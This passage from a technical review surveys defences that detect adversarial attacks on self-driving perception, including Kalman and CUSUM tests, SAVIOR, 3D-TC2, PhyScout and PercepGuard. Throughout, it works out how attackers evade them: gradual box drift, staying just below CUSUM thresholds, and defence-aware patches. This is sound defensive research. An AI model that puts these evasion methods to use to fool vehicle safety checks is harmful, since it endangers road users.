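Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the object detector but not SCEME. A year later, several of the same researchers tested an attacker who knows about the defence and also changes the rest of the picture so that the false object fits in (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021, in *ADC*). In one example, the object detector labelled the attacked car a "TV monitor" and also found a "table" in the car park.

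Yin and colleagues report how often the attack fooled the object detector and how many of those cases then passed the check. Multiplying the two gives the share of all attempts that achieved both:

| Attack goal | PASCAL VOC, pipeline-aware | PASCAL VOC, defence-aware | MS COCO, pipeline-aware | MS COCO, defence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | 19% | 80% | 11% | 73% |
| Removal | 30% | 86% | 11% | 69% |
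| Creation | 39% | 66% | 15% | 57% |

The threshold in these tests already favoured the defence, because it allowed false alarms on one in ten clean pictures. On video at 30 frames per second, that rate would mean about three false alarms every second. A threshold that raised fewer false alarms would let even more attacks through.

Keeping the networks' weights secret hardly helped. An attacker who knew only the design, and trained a substitute system on other images, still succeeded in 81% of misclassification attempts on PASCAL VOC. Yin and colleagues found that restricting changes to the target object helped more, reducing success to 59% for misclassification and 33% for creation, though removal still worked 79% of the time. This restriction is closer to what an attacker with a printed patch would face, but these attacks were still digital. Success also tended to fall as the number of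 objects in an image rose, probably because the attacker has to make more objects consistent with one another.

Some false labels fit the scene without any such effort. If a patch makes the detector label the car ahead as a "person" on a city street, the surroundings give little reason for suspicion, because people and cars often appear together there. If the patch works in every frame, neighbouring frames agree as well. Only the box's car-like shape and speed show that the label is false. SCEME checks each frame separately, AdvIT used at most five previous frames in its tests, and Li and Velipasalar's rule measures only how long a disturbance lasts. None of them had a description of how a person or a car normally moves over many frames. Man and colleagues later included one in their own attack detector, PercepGuard, which they compared with SCEME on driving video.

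## Rules built from motion and geometry

A tracker predicts where each box will be in the next frame, so an attack detector can measure how far the new box is from the prediction. Several checks published between 2020 and 2025 start from this idea. Some predict the motion of the vehicle that carries the sensors, and others predict where objects, or points on their surfaces, should appear next. These checks work best against sudden changes, such as a false obstacle on an empty road, and much less well against an attacker who makes changes gradually.

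### Testing the innovation

The Kalman filter already provides the two numbers that the simplest test needs. One is the innovation $\nu$. The other is the variance that the filter expects the innovation to have, which is the prediction variance $P$ plus the noise variance $R$. The test squares the innovation and divides it by this variance:

$$d^2 = \frac{\nu^2}{P+R}$$

If the noise is Gaussian and the filter's settings are right, $d^2$ stays below 6.63 for 99% of clean measurements. (That is the 99% point of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A test on horizontal and vertical position together would use 9.21.)

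Suppose the filter predicts that a car will be at 200 pixels, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, and the object detector puts it at 218. Then $d^2$ is 18²/25 = 12.96, and the test raises an alarm, as it would for any detection more than about 13 pixels from the prediction. The 50-pixel shift that hijacked a track in the earlier example would give a $d^2$ of 100.

Now suppose the car stays still in the picture and the attacker moves its box 4 pixels further away in every frame. The first innovation is 4 pixels, so $d^2$ is 16/25 = 0.64. With the gains from the earlier example (0.8 for position and 0.3 for velocity), the next three innovations are 3.6, 2.4 and 1.5 pixels, ignoring noise. They shrink because the filter gradually adds the drift to its estimate of the car's velocity. By the sixth frame the innovation is below half a pixel. After a second at 30 frames per second, the box is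 120 pixels from the car, but $d^2$ has never come near the test's limit.

Lowering the limit would cause too many false alarms. Even at 6.63, one in a hundred clean measurements exceeds the limit, so ten tracks at 30 frames per second would produce about three false alarms every second. That rate assumes Gaussian noise, and real traffic produces more false alarms because cars brake and turn while the filter assumes a constant velocity.

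### Adding up small errors

A second test keeps a running total of the errors, so that several moderate ones can trigger an alarm together. Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, use a standard method of this kind called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

$$C_{k+1} = \max(0,\; C_k + |\nu_k| - b)$$

The allowance $b$ is a little larger than a typical clean error, so the total $C$ stays near zero in normal operation. The alarm goes off when $C$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

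With a standard deviation of 5 pixels, a clean innovation averages 4 pixels in size, so $b$ could be 5 and $\tau$ could be 30. If an attacker makes the box accelerate away from the car, adding 3 pixels per frame to its speed in every frame, the filter always lags behind and the innovation settles at 10 pixels. The resulting $d^2$ of 4 passes the single-frame test every time, but the total grows by 5 pixels per frame and exceeds 30 within seven frames.

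The steady drift of 4 pixels per frame still goes undetected. Its largest innovation is smaller than the allowance, so the total stays at zero. Summing helps only when the error persists, and here the filter removes the error by including the false velocity in its estimate of the object's motion.

An attacker who knows the settings can do better still. Quinonez and colleagues work out the largest false measurement that never triggers the alarm, which differs from the prediction by

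$$\tau + b - C_k$$

In the example, the attacker could jump 35 pixels in the first frame and then stay 5 pixels beyond the prediction indefinitely. Running the single-frame test as well would limit the initial jump to about 13 pixels, but it wouldn't stop the steady push. Each 5-pixel push adds 1.5 pixels per frame to the estimated velocity, and because neither test limits how fast a car can move, the track is more than 700 pixels off after one second.

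### Predicting a vehicle's own motion

These tests work better when the prediction uses information that the attacker doesn't control. SAVIOR has such information because it protects the vehicle's own sensors, so it can use the commands that the software has sent to the motors or the steering.

Researchers call this approach physical-invariant checking. Akowuah and Kong define a physical invariant as a property that always holds for a physical system, because its state changes according to physical laws. For a car, Quinonez and colleagues use equations that link the steering angle $\delta$ and the speed $v$ to the rate at which the car turns, $\dot\psi$:

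$$\beta = \tan^{-1}\!\left(\frac{l_r}{l_r+l_f}\tan\delta\right), \qquad \dot\psi = \frac{v}{l_r}\sin\beta$$

Here $l_f$ and $l_r$ are the distances from the car's centre of mass to its front and rear axles. If both are 1.35 metres, a car moving at 5 metres per second with its wheels turned by 10 degrees should turn at about 19 degrees per second, so a gyroscope reading of zero would contradict the steering command.

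SAVIOR models a four-rotor drone with twelve equations of motion. It takes the form of the equations from physics and gets constants, such as the drone's moments of inertia and the thrust of its rotors, from recorded flights. During a flight, an extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear equations, predicts the next sensor readings, and CUSUM adds up the prediction errors.

In tests on a drone's gyroscope, SAVIOR detected almost every attack with a false alarm rate below 2%. An earlier method, which used linear equations and added up errors over fixed periods, detected as many only with a false alarm rate of about 40%. SAVIOR also detected a false GPS position within 0.2 seconds.

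Quinonez and colleagues then measured how much harm an attacker could do while staying just below the alarm threshold. With the earlier method, 20 seconds of false altitude readings crashed a simulated drone. With SAVIOR, the drone drifted slowly from its altitude and recovered when the attack ended. This is a useful way to judge a model-based check, because any threshold leaves some room for attacks too small to trigger it. The physical model also has to be complete. In simulation, gusts of wind caused false alarms until the team added wind measurements to the model.

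In one of the SAVIOR tests, a small car was following a line on the ground when a false image replaced its camera's picture and shifted the line by half a metre. SAVIOR raised the alarm after 0.1 seconds, though a sudden jump like this is the easy case to detect.

The method doesn't transfer well to the other objects in the picture. A self-driving car can measure its own steering angle but not that of the car ahead, so it has to estimate that car's motion from the same bounding boxes that the attacker may be changing.

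### Objects without a past

A motion check has more evidence to use against creation attacks. A real car usually comes into view at a distance or at the edge of the picture, and the detector picks it up in successive frames as it approaches. A false car that appears eight metres ahead on an open road has no earlier detections.

You, Hau and Demetriou (2021), in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, use this difference to protect LiDAR sensors. An attacker can send the sensor false return signals, which add points to its 3D picture of the scene. Enough points in the right pattern make the object detector report a car. Their check, 3D-TC2, compares that report with a prediction from earlier frames:

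1. The object detector finds objects in the current frame.
2. A separate network, MotionNet, takes the previous 20 frames and predicts what the current one should contain. Its output is a map of the scene from above, divided into small cells, each labelled as vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle, other object or background.
3. The program draws the detected boxes on this map.
4. It counts the labels inside each box. If the most common label differs from the object detector's class, it raises an alarm.

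When a false car has just appeared, most of the cells inside its box should be background. The counting rule is written by hand, but a network trained on recorded traffic makes the prediction, so 3D-TC2 is only partly a model-based check.

You et al. added one false object to each of 362 nuScenes frames, five to eight metres in front of the vehicle. They used two object detectors, PointPillars and SECOND.

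| False object | Detection rate with PointPillars | Detection rate with SECOND |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| Pedestrian | 56.9% | 47.5% |
| Cyclist | 95.0% | 45.8% |

For cars, they also report a "recall" of at least 91%, which they describe as how well the program recognises both false and genuine objects. This isn't the usual meaning of the word, and they give no separate false alarm rate. The 95% for cyclists is less impressive than it looks, because the rule would probably flag many real cyclists too. In clean scenes, only 12 of the 989 cells inside nearby cyclists' boxes had the bicycle label.

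You et al. attribute the weak results for small objects to MotionNet, which classifies pedestrians and cyclists much less accurately than cars. That can't be the whole explanation, because a network that misses pedestrians should label the empty road as background, and the check would then catch the false pedestrian.

The reported speed with PointPillars is 41 frames per second, a figure that combines the team's own timings with published running times for the networks. With SECOND, which is slower, the rate would drop to about 18.

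The main gap is that every false object in the test lasted for a single frame. The team left attacks over consecutive frames to future work. At the 20 frames per second of these recordings, MotionNet uses the past second of frames. If an attacker keeps a false car in place for that long, it appears in all of those frames, and the prediction may well include it. An attack detector could still catch the car when it first appears, but only if the system acts on that first alarm.

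Acting on the check's result is risky because real objects can also appear suddenly, as when a child steps out from behind a parked van. You et al. say that the vehicle should prioritize avoiding a collision, since the check will sometimes be wrong. But if the car brakes for every suspicious obstacle, an attacker can still stop it with a fake one.

### Comparing the picture with the claimed position

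A false object can also contradict the geometry of the scene. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with ordinary image processing and no neural network of its own. The method comes from robots that locate themselves by following fixed points in camera images.

1. **Find keypoints.** The program looks for small, distinctive spots such as corners. It compares a pixel with 16 others on a circle around it, and keeps the pixel if 12 in a row are clearly brighter or darker. Each keypoint gets a code of 256 bits that describes its surroundings.
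2. **Triangulate.** When the same keypoint appears in frames taken from different positions, the program can calculate where it is in three dimensions. It keeps only points that it can find again reliably.
3. **Project.** From the expected motion since the last frame, the program calculates where each 3D point should now appear in the picture.
4. **Match.** Near each projected point, it looks for the keypoint with the most similar code.
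5. **Measure.** It adjusts its estimates to fit the matched pairs as well as possible, and then takes the mean remaining error.

A point $X$ metres to the side of the camera and $Z$ metres ahead appears $fX/Z$ pixels from the centre of the image, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose $f$ is 1,000 and the attacker has inserted a false obstacle eight metres ahead. The box around this obstacle contains only a distant kerb. A point on the kerb, 30 metres ahead and 1.5 metres to the right, appears 1,000 × 1.5/30 = 50 pixels from the centre. PhyScout replaces the point's distance with the eight metres claimed for the obstacle, which means the point should appear 187.5 pixels from the centre. No keypoint there matches it properly, so the error rises.

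For some attacks, though, the sign of trouble is an error that stays low. If a car has really gone, the points on it should no longer match anything. If they still match and the box has disappeared, the object detector has probably missed the car. PhyScout therefore has a separate rule for each kind of conflict:

| Attack | Rule for raising the alarm |
|---|---|
| The vehicle's own position jumps | The position changes too much, but the matching error over the whole picture stays low |
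| The vehicle's own position drifts | The matching error over the whole picture is high |
| Creation | The matching error inside the new box is high |
| Removal | A box disappears, but the matching error where it should be stays low |
| Misclassification | An object's class changes, but the matching error inside its box stays low |

Xu and colleagues tested these rules in a driving simulator with Apollo, writing the false values directly into Apollo's internal messages. PhyScout detected all the attacks. When a false obstacle appeared, the error rose above its limit of 10 in the same frame. When the attack hid a car or relabelled it as a bird, the error stayed far below 10, as the rules require.

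The perfect score calls for some caution because the team chose the limits by running each attack in five scenes and picking values that covered all of them. A false box in a message is also easier to expose than a false object in front of the camera, because nothing in the picture supports the box. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that physical attacks could affect the keypoints differently.

PhyScout takes 55 to 75 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and almost all of that time goes to finding keypoints. Apollo needs 208 milliseconds to turn a false detection into a driving command, so PhyScout's alarm can arrive in time to stop the command.

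In the physical test, a small vehicle drove indoors at one metre per second towards printed stop signs, some altered to hide them from the object detector. PhyScout detected every attack and raised no false alarms. The paper reports twenty trials in one place and ten in another. With ten trials, a system that detects 74% of attacks on average would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

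Xu and colleagues also tried to disturb the check. In a picture from KITTI, they had to move more than 62% of the keypoints to affect the result, which would take many patches. Single patches of up to 96 × 96 pixels, designed to raise the error, had little effect. They measured the error over the whole picture in both tests, but the rules for removal and misclassification use only the points inside one box, and a screen on the back of a car can cover many of those. For these two attacks, a high error prevents the alarm. An attacker might be able to raise the error inside the box by constantly changing the pattern on the screen, but the team didn't test this.

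In 2025, Xu, Deng and Zhang extended the method to other robots in *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry*. They report a success rate of 99.5% over four kinds of attack, with delays of 64 to 82 milliseconds. The rate was zero in fog, where the object detector's boxes flickered and the program couldn't find reliable keypoints. False alarms also appeared at motorway speeds, where fewer points stay in view long enough to be useful. The team set the method's four limits by hand. They mention false obstacles as a threat but report no test of them, so the evidence for detecting them still comes from the 2024 simulation.

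### Images inserted into the lens or the cable

The projector attack in *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* creates false objects from "ghosts", which are reflections of the projector's light inside the camera's lens. A ghost's position in the image depends on the angle between the projector and the camera, not on any object at that spot.

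The countermeasure looks for ghosts in the picture and checks whether one overlaps a detected object. A harmless reflection can also overlap a real object, so the countermeasure also checks consistency over time to remove false alarms. In the worst case, the equal error rate was 5%, meaning that at one threshold setting it missed 5% of attacks and raised false alarms in 5% of clean cases. That is good for an attack this flexible, but it is too many false alarms for a car that would brake or ignore an obstacle based on the result.

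Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, studied an attacker who has broken into a car's internal network and alters camera images in transit. The attacker tries to make the software stop the car by showing it a false stop sign or red light. The attacker can replace a whole frame, replace a horizontal strip, or copy a strip from the previous frame and add only the sign. The false data just need to arrive before the real data.

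The first attempts to detect this attack compared neighbouring frames. One test measured the change in the distribution of colours, and another followed distinctive points from frame to frame. Both worked well when the attacker replaced the whole frame. But they did no better than guessing on the varied driving videos of Berkeley Deep Drive when the attacker added only a sign, because a small sign changes too little of the picture.

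Checking the sign's own geometry would provide more evidence, though Peri and Wool didn't try it. The car needs to see the sign for about 2.5 seconds before it stops. If it drives at 10 metres per second towards a real sign 40 metres away, the distance shrinks to 15 metres in that time. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the image of a sign 0.75 metres wide would grow from 19 to 50 pixels across. A pasted sign that stays the same size would be easy to detect, but an attacker who knows the car's speed can calculate the correct growth and resize the pasted sign to match.

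Peri and Wool's own solution instead sets the camera to a slightly different width for every frame, chosen at random and known only to the defender. If a false frame has the wrong width, the program detects it. A false strip or sign prepared for the wrong width comes out slanted and in the wrong colours, and the object detector usually fails to recognise it.

With only two possible widths, an attacker guesses right half the time. But the sign has to be visible in at least 52 frames in a row at 20 frames per second. If the guesses are independent, the expected wait for such a run is about 15 million years. In trials with recorded drives, the best attack showed a stop sign for 0.2 seconds, with a probability of 0.2%. The defence assumes that the attacker can't read the commands that set the width and can't rebuild the current frame fast enough. It also doesn't protect against a false sign in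 front of the camera, because the camera records that sign at the correct width.

### False objects that stay consistent

Many attacks succeed in only some frames. A patch may work at one distance or angle and fail at another, so a false object comes and goes, or a real one keeps changing class. Xu and colleagues rely on this in their rules for removal and misclassification, which raise an alarm only when a box disappears or a class changes. Object detectors also lose boxes and change classes when there is no attack, especially with small or partly hidden objects, so these rules can raise false alarms.

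These rules can't detect a steady attack, such as one that hides a parked car from the first frame. You et al. expect 3D-TC2 to fail in the same situation.

A false object is equally hard to detect if something real stands in its place, such as a life-size photograph of a pedestrian on a board beside the road. The points on the photograph triangulate to the board's actual location, and the image grows at the right rate as the car approaches, so only the class is wrong. A picture projected flat onto the road should be easier to detect, because its points lie at different distances along the road surface instead of at the single distance claimed for a pedestrian. Xu and colleagues didn't test either case.

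A car that the object detector labels a "person" from the moment it comes into view also passes these checks, because its innovations are small, its keypoints match and its class never changes. None of PhyScout's rules compare an object's class with how it moves.

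## Learning how each class of object moves

Man and colleagues presented PercepGuard in 2023. It compares the class that the object detector assigns to an object with the class that a neural network predicts from the object's track alone, a check that the motion and geometry rules do not make. They describe it as the first attack detector to use an object's spatio-temporal consistency against misclassification.

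### Why rules are hard to write

An earlier defence for traffic signs checks against each other attributes that are easy to describe by hand, like a stop sign's eight sides, red colour and the word "STOP". Man and colleagues argue that movement can't be described this way, because positions and speeds vary continuously and no single movement is necessary for an object to be a car.

The obvious rule, that people move more slowly than cars, fails in the picture, because the movement of the boxes includes the camera's own.

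Object positions and movements still follow statistical patterns. In the BDD driving videos, cars appear mostly near the centre and people mostly at the sides. Man and colleagues also followed objects that started near the centre. Five frames later, the cars tended to still be there, but the pedestrians tended to have moved right. A person on the pavement appears near the centre from far away and moves towards the edge as the car with the camera approaches.

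These patterns depend on the country and the camera. The BDD videos come from the United States, where the nearer pavement is on the right, and Man and colleagues advise against using a network trained on them in the United Kingdom without further training. They also assume that the camera's position and direction are fixed.

### The algorithm

PercepGuard is a learned check built on a recurrent neural network, a type of network that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward. For each tracked object, the program repeats four steps whenever a new box arrives:

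1. **Describe the box.** The input is four numbers: the box's centre coordinates $x$ and $y$, its height $h$ and its width $w$, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
2. **Update the hidden state.** The network combines the new box with its hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises all the earlier boxes.
3. **Name a class.** A final layer turns the hidden state into one probability for each class, and the program picks the class with the highest.
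4. **Compare.** If the track is long enough and this class differs from the object detector's, the program raises an alarm.

With $b_t$ for the box in frame $t$ and $g_t$ for the hidden state after it, the steps are

$$g_t = R_\theta(b_t,\, g_{t-1}), \qquad c'_t = \arg\max_k\, C(g_t)[k]$$

and the alarm condition is

$$t \ge \tau_F \quad \text{and} \quad c'_t \neq c$$

Here $R_\theta$ is the recurrent layer, whose weights $\theta$ are the same for every frame, $C$ is the final layer, $c$ is the object detector's class and $\tau_F$ is the minimum number of frames. The recurrent layer is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a common design that learns which parts of the old state to keep and which to overwrite. With 50 memory units and four inputs, it has 4 × (50 × 54 + 50) = 11,000 weights, compared with tens of millions in an object detector such as YOLOv3. The program needs to store only the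 latest state for each object, not the whole track.

Suppose a patch makes the object detector label the car ahead a "person". The car's box is wide, sits near the centre of the picture, and barely moves over five frames. The network never receives the pixels or the false label, so the patch can affect it only by changing the box. The network might give "car" a probability of 78% and "person" 5%, the values in Man and colleagues' illustration. The program raises an alarm because the network's class, "car", differs from the object detector's.

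Despite the paper's title, the car's shape in this example distinguishes it from a person more than its movement does. A pedestrian standing in front of a stopped camera vehicle would hardly move in the picture either, and the basic version of PercepGuard cannot tell whether the camera vehicle is moving. If the attacker could also make the box tall and narrow, the network might accept the label "person". Attackers who knew about the defence exploited this weakness in simulation. A second version of PercepGuard counters it by adding vehicle data, such as the camera vehicle's speed, to the four box numbers.

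An alarm doesn't show which of the two classes is right. Man and colleagues recommend warning the software that plans the driving rather than telling it to ignore the object, because some alarms will be false and the "person" may be real.

### False alarms on clean video

For real traffic, Man and colleagues used the part of BDD with labelled tracks, which has 1,400 training videos and 200 test videos, each 40 seconds long. Because some classes are far more common than others, they selected about 5,000 objects from five classes (bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks). They also recorded 1,000 videos in the driving simulator CARLA, with three classes (vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs).

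The team trained the network on hand-drawn boxes but tested it on boxes from YOLOv3. They joined the YOLOv3 boxes into tracks by using SORT's overlap (IoU) matching to pair each one with a hand-drawn box. The tests therefore include YOLOv3's inaccurate boxes but probably few of a real tracker's mistakes, such as swapping two pedestrians who cross paths.

On BDD, the network classified 95% of tracks correctly, which Man and colleagues report as a false alarm rate of 5%. On CARLA, the rate was 8%. They attribute the difference to YOLOv3, which was trained on real photographs and draws less accurate boxes on simulated images. The CARLA rate stayed at about 8% when speed data was added.

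A false alarm rate of five per cent is high for a busy street. The labelled BDD videos contain about 130,000 objects in 1,600 clips, or roughly 80 per 40-second clip. If the rate held for all of them, PercepGuard would raise about four false alarms per clip, or six a minute. Some of these may be harmless. Labelling a truck as a "car" counts as an error, although a driving system would treat the two much alike, and Man and colleagues argue that broad categories are enough for safety.

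Accuracy stopped improving after four or five frames. Man and colleagues convert five frames to 0.17 seconds, assuming 30 frames per second, but both of their datasets have five frames per second. At that rate, the first and fifth frames are 0.8 seconds apart, and a car at 30 mph travels about 11 metres in that time. The same network wouldn't necessarily work as well on every frame of a 30-frame-per-second video, since objects would move only a sixth as far between frames as they did in training. A network trained at the higher rate might need only 0.17 seconds of video, but the published tests don't show this.

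### Attackers who don't know about the check

The main test simulated a pipeline-aware attacker who inserted a computed patch into recorded BDD video to make the object detector label a car as a person. The smallest patches, 20 × 20 pixels in a 416 × 416 image, fooled the detector in 83.47% of cases, and PercepGuard detected 99.63% of those successful attacks. Patches of 40 × 40 and 60 × 60 pixels fooled the detector in 89.41% and 92.94% of cases, and PercepGuard detected all of those successful attacks.

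A bigger patch made the object detector easier to fool without making the attack harder to detect. This attacker optimises only the class, so the boxes stay car-shaped however large the patch is. The result is strong, but it covers only one pair of classes, whose boxes look very different. PercepGuard would have less evidence if an attack turned a cyclist into a pedestrian. Man and colleagues also don't report how the network does with shape alone or movement alone, so it is unknown how much each contributes.

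### Comparison with single-frame checks

Man and colleagues compared PercepGuard with two attack detectors that examine one frame at a time. They were SCEME, the check based on scene context, and NIC, which looks for unusual patterns of activity inside an image classifier. NIC scores the activity in each layer and each pair of neighbouring layers, then combines the scores to decide whether the input is an attack.

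To judge a whole track, the team used either the share of frames that each method flagged or the longest run of flagged frames. The share worked better.

NIC did worse than PercepGuard in every comparison. It was at a disadvantage because it works only with image classifiers, while the attacks targeted an object detector. The team therefore had to cut each object out of the video and train separate classifiers on the cut-outs. NIC also failed to detect attacks that covered the car with an ordinary picture of something else. Such a picture contains no optimised noise, so it causes no unusual activity in the network. PercepGuard doesn't depend on how the attacker produces the false label.

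SCEME came much closer to matching PercepGuard. Because SCEME doesn't work with YOLOv3, the team compared the two using the object detector Faster R-CNN, with digital noise that made it classify cars as persons. PercepGuard detected 98% of these attacks with a false alarm rate of 5%, nearly the same as with YOLOv3. When the team varied the alarm threshold, PercepGuard offered a better trade-off between detections and false alarms than SCEME. Its results also stayed steady whether there was one object in the picture or five, while SCEME's varied.

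The comparison slightly favours PercepGuard, because the team reduced SCEME's score for each frame to a yes or no before combining the frames, which discards how suspicious each frame was. SCEME's features themselves seem adequate. When the team fed part of its context profiles, 4,096 numbers per frame, into a larger recurrent network over five frames, the network detected 98% of 200 attacked sequences with a false alarm rate of 3%. Appearance and scene context, followed over time, therefore did about as well as PercepGuard's boxes, which is perhaps surprising given that the boxes supply only four numbers per frame.

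### Training in a simulator

Labelling real video by hand is expensive, while a simulator produces labels automatically. Man and colleagues therefore trained the network only on data from the CARLA simulator and tested it on real video from BDD. It wrongly flagged 17% of clean tracks, more than three times the rate after training on real video. Against pipeline-aware attackers with the smallest patches, the detection rate fell from 99.63% to 92%.

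Some of what the network learned in the simulator holds on real streets, but not enough for use in a car. Man and colleagues suggest training on a large simulated dataset first and then adjusting the network with a small amount of real video. They didn't test how much real video that would take.

### Road tests with a monitor and a projector

For the road tests, the team mounted a 40-inch monitor on the back of a pickup truck and followed the truck in a second vehicle with a dashboard camera. In other runs, a small projector on the second vehicle's dashboard cast the pattern onto the truck. They drove in a campus car park by day and night, but on a campus street only at night, because sunlight made the images from both devices hard to see. People drove both vehicles, and the software analysed the video afterwards.

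Some attacks showed ordinary pictures of people or stop signs. Others used patches that the team had optimised on earlier video of the same area to change the label "truck" to "person". The team had to correct the colours by hand because neither the devices nor the camera reproduced them exactly. An attack counted as effective if the false class lasted for three frames in a row.

| Attack | Device | Share that fooled the object detector | PercepGuard's detection rate |
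|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of people | Monitor | 63.2% | 83.3% |
| Pictures of people | Projector | 58.8% | 100% |
| Pictures of stop signs | Monitor | 40.0% | 100% |
| Pictures of stop signs | Projector | 20.0% | 100% |
| Patch, pipeline-aware | Monitor | 52.2% | 100% |
| Patch, pipeline-aware | Projector | 27.3% | 100% |
| Patch, defence-aware | Monitor | 45.5% | 100% |
| Patch, defence-aware | Projector | 20.0% | 100% |

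PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. In both misses, the monitor showed pictures of people while the two vehicles moved at about 2 mph. This version of PercepGuard used the camera vehicle's speed, and 2 mph is normal for a pedestrian, so the "person" on the truck was moving plausibly. Man and colleagues point out that a human driver could deal with such cases in time. A needless stop at walking pace would also do little harm.

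The pictures of stop signs were easier to detect as fakes because a real stop sign doesn't travel down the road. They fooled the object detector less often than the pictures of people did, perhaps because they showed the sign without a pole.

The table covers only 45 effective attacks. The first row has two misses and a detection rate of 83.3%, which implies twelve effective attacks. That leaves 33 for the other seven rows, fewer than five each on average. Even for all 45 together, the result is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere between about 85% and 99%.

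A bigger gap is that there is no false alarm rate for these drives. The network was trained on CARLA, and a version without speed data, also trained on CARLA, raised false alarms on 17% of clean BDD tracks. Speed data might lower that figure on real roads, although it made no difference on clean simulated video. Without a test on ordinary traffic from the same camera, it is hard to know how selective the network was in raising the 43 alarms.

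PercepGuard's perfect score against defence-aware patches is also partly due to the attackers' difficulties. The patches were meant to give the truck a person's boxes, but they made the boxes jump about even more outdoors than in simulation, which helped PercepGuard detect the attack. A brighter or steadier display might make the attack harder to detect. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026), which presents a later defence that combines movement with appearance, describes PercepGuard as filtering out this jitter, but PercepGuard's published algorithm has no such filter.

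### Results from other researchers

Two other teams compared PercepGuard with their own defences, and both got weaker results for it than the original tests did. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) used 147 sequences in which an attack made YOLOv3 label cars from BDD as pedestrians, much as in the original tests. PercepGuard's F1 score was 0.781, compared with 0.812 to 0.834 for three versions of the team's own method.

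The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real. A score of 0.781 could mean that PercepGuard caught every attack but more than a third of its alarms were false, or that it raised no false alarms but missed more than a third of the attacks. With equal numbers of clean and attacked tracks, the rates Man and colleagues measured would give a score of about 0.97.

*PhySense* (Yu et al., 2024) used PercepGuard's released code with its original settings. PercepGuard detected 95.9% of attacks, close to the original figure, but its false alarm rate was 23.3% instead of 5%. It recognised vehicles well but often mistook pedestrians and cyclists for vehicles.

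Yu and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that the network learned during training to associate boxes distorted by an attack with vehicles. This would require attacked tracks in the training data, but Man and colleagues describe training on clean, hand-drawn boxes. The second, more convincing reason is that an attack often makes the object detector lose an object for a few frames, and PercepGuard's input doesn't record the time between boxes. If a cyclist moves 10 pixels per frame and two frames are missing, the next box is 30 pixels away, and the network treats this as a single step at three times the speed. Object detectors also lose objects in ordinary traffic, so the same weakness could cause false alarms without an attack.

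### Removal and small shifts

PercepGuard can't detect removal attacks because it runs only when a new box arrives and has no rule for judging why a track ended. Such a rule would need further evidence, since tracks also end when an object leaves the picture or passes behind something. Man and colleagues suggest comparing the objects detected by the camera with distances measured by LiDAR, which assumes the attacker hasn't fooled both sensors.

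PercepGuard is expected to detect some creation and hijacking attacks. The road tests support this for creation, since the object detector often found the truck as well as the person or stop sign shown on its monitor, so the picture in effect added an object. For hijacking, the only support is an argument that the false box is hard to move consistently because the patch is fixed to the car. But PercepGuard raises no alarm if a hijacked car's false path still looks like a car's.

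*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested an attack of this general kind. The attacker places pieces of cardboard around a parked car so that an approaching vehicle's LiDAR software gets the car's position wrong, usually by less than a metre. The vehicle's software may then predict that the parked car will pull out, which makes the vehicle brake. PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes.

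The attack also made the parked car appear to turn sharply from one frame to the next, sometimes right round. PercepGuard's four box numbers don't include the direction in which a car is facing. A hand-written rule can use that direction. For a car with speed $v$, wheelbase $L_w$ and maximum steering angle $\theta_{\max}$, the largest possible turn in a time step $\Delta t$ is roughly

$$\Delta h_{\max} = \frac{v\,\Delta t\,\tan\theta_{\max}}{L_w}$$

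The rule flags a scene if the car exceeds this limit in at least two frames. It caught 178 of the 400 scenes. When the software replaced the impossible positions and directions with predicted ones, the collision rate fell from 40% to 25%.

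## When the attacker also knows the defence

PercepGuard's code is public, so an attacker can study it and design attacks to evade it. Man and colleagues simulated attackers who do this and also know the weights of both the object detector and PercepGuard's network.

### One patch, two goals

The attacker adds a change $\Delta$ to the frames of a video. As before, $c$ is the object detector's class and $c'$ is the class that PercepGuard's network infers from the boxes. With $\bar c$ for the false class that the attacker wants, the problem is

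$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert\Delta\rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad c = \bar c \ \text{ and } \ c' = \bar c$$

The attacker wants the smallest change that makes the object detector label the car a "person" and also gives the car a track that looks like a person's. PercepGuard then raises no alarm, because the class it infers from the track matches the detector's label. A pipeline-aware attacker solves the same problem without requiring the track to look like a person's.

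Changing the label and changing the box conflict because the attacker must use the same pixels for both. A pattern chosen only to produce the false label leaves the box roughly where it was, around the car. Fewer patterns work if the box must also become tall and narrow, and some that reshape the box weaken the false label. Because the patch has to stay on the car, the attacker can change the box's shape more easily than its position.

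The results on the BDD dataset of real driving videos show how much this conflict hinders the attacker. Every attack aimed to get a car labelled as a "person".

| Patch size in pixels | Misclassification rate, pipeline-aware | Misclassification rate, defence-aware | Detection rate, defence-aware | Attack success rate, defence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 83.5% | 73.3% | 98.7% | 0.9% |
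| 40 × 40 | 89.4% | 80.5% | 90.3% | 7.8% |
| 60 × 60 | 92.9% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 12.6% |

When attackers also tried to evade PercepGuard, the misclassification rate fell by ten percentage points with the smallest patch but by only five with the largest, presumably because a larger patch leaves more room to both cause misclassification and evade detection. Defence-aware attackers, unlike pipeline-aware ones, became harder to catch with a larger patch, and their success rate rose from under 1% to about one in eight.

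A 60 × 60 patch covers only 2% of the image, but Man and colleagues point out that this is enough to hide the whole rear of most cars in BDD. Even so, PercepGuard did far better than SCEME. More than half of Yin and colleagues' misclassification attempts against SCEME succeeded, even when they changed only the target object. The comparison is rough because the images and attacks were different.

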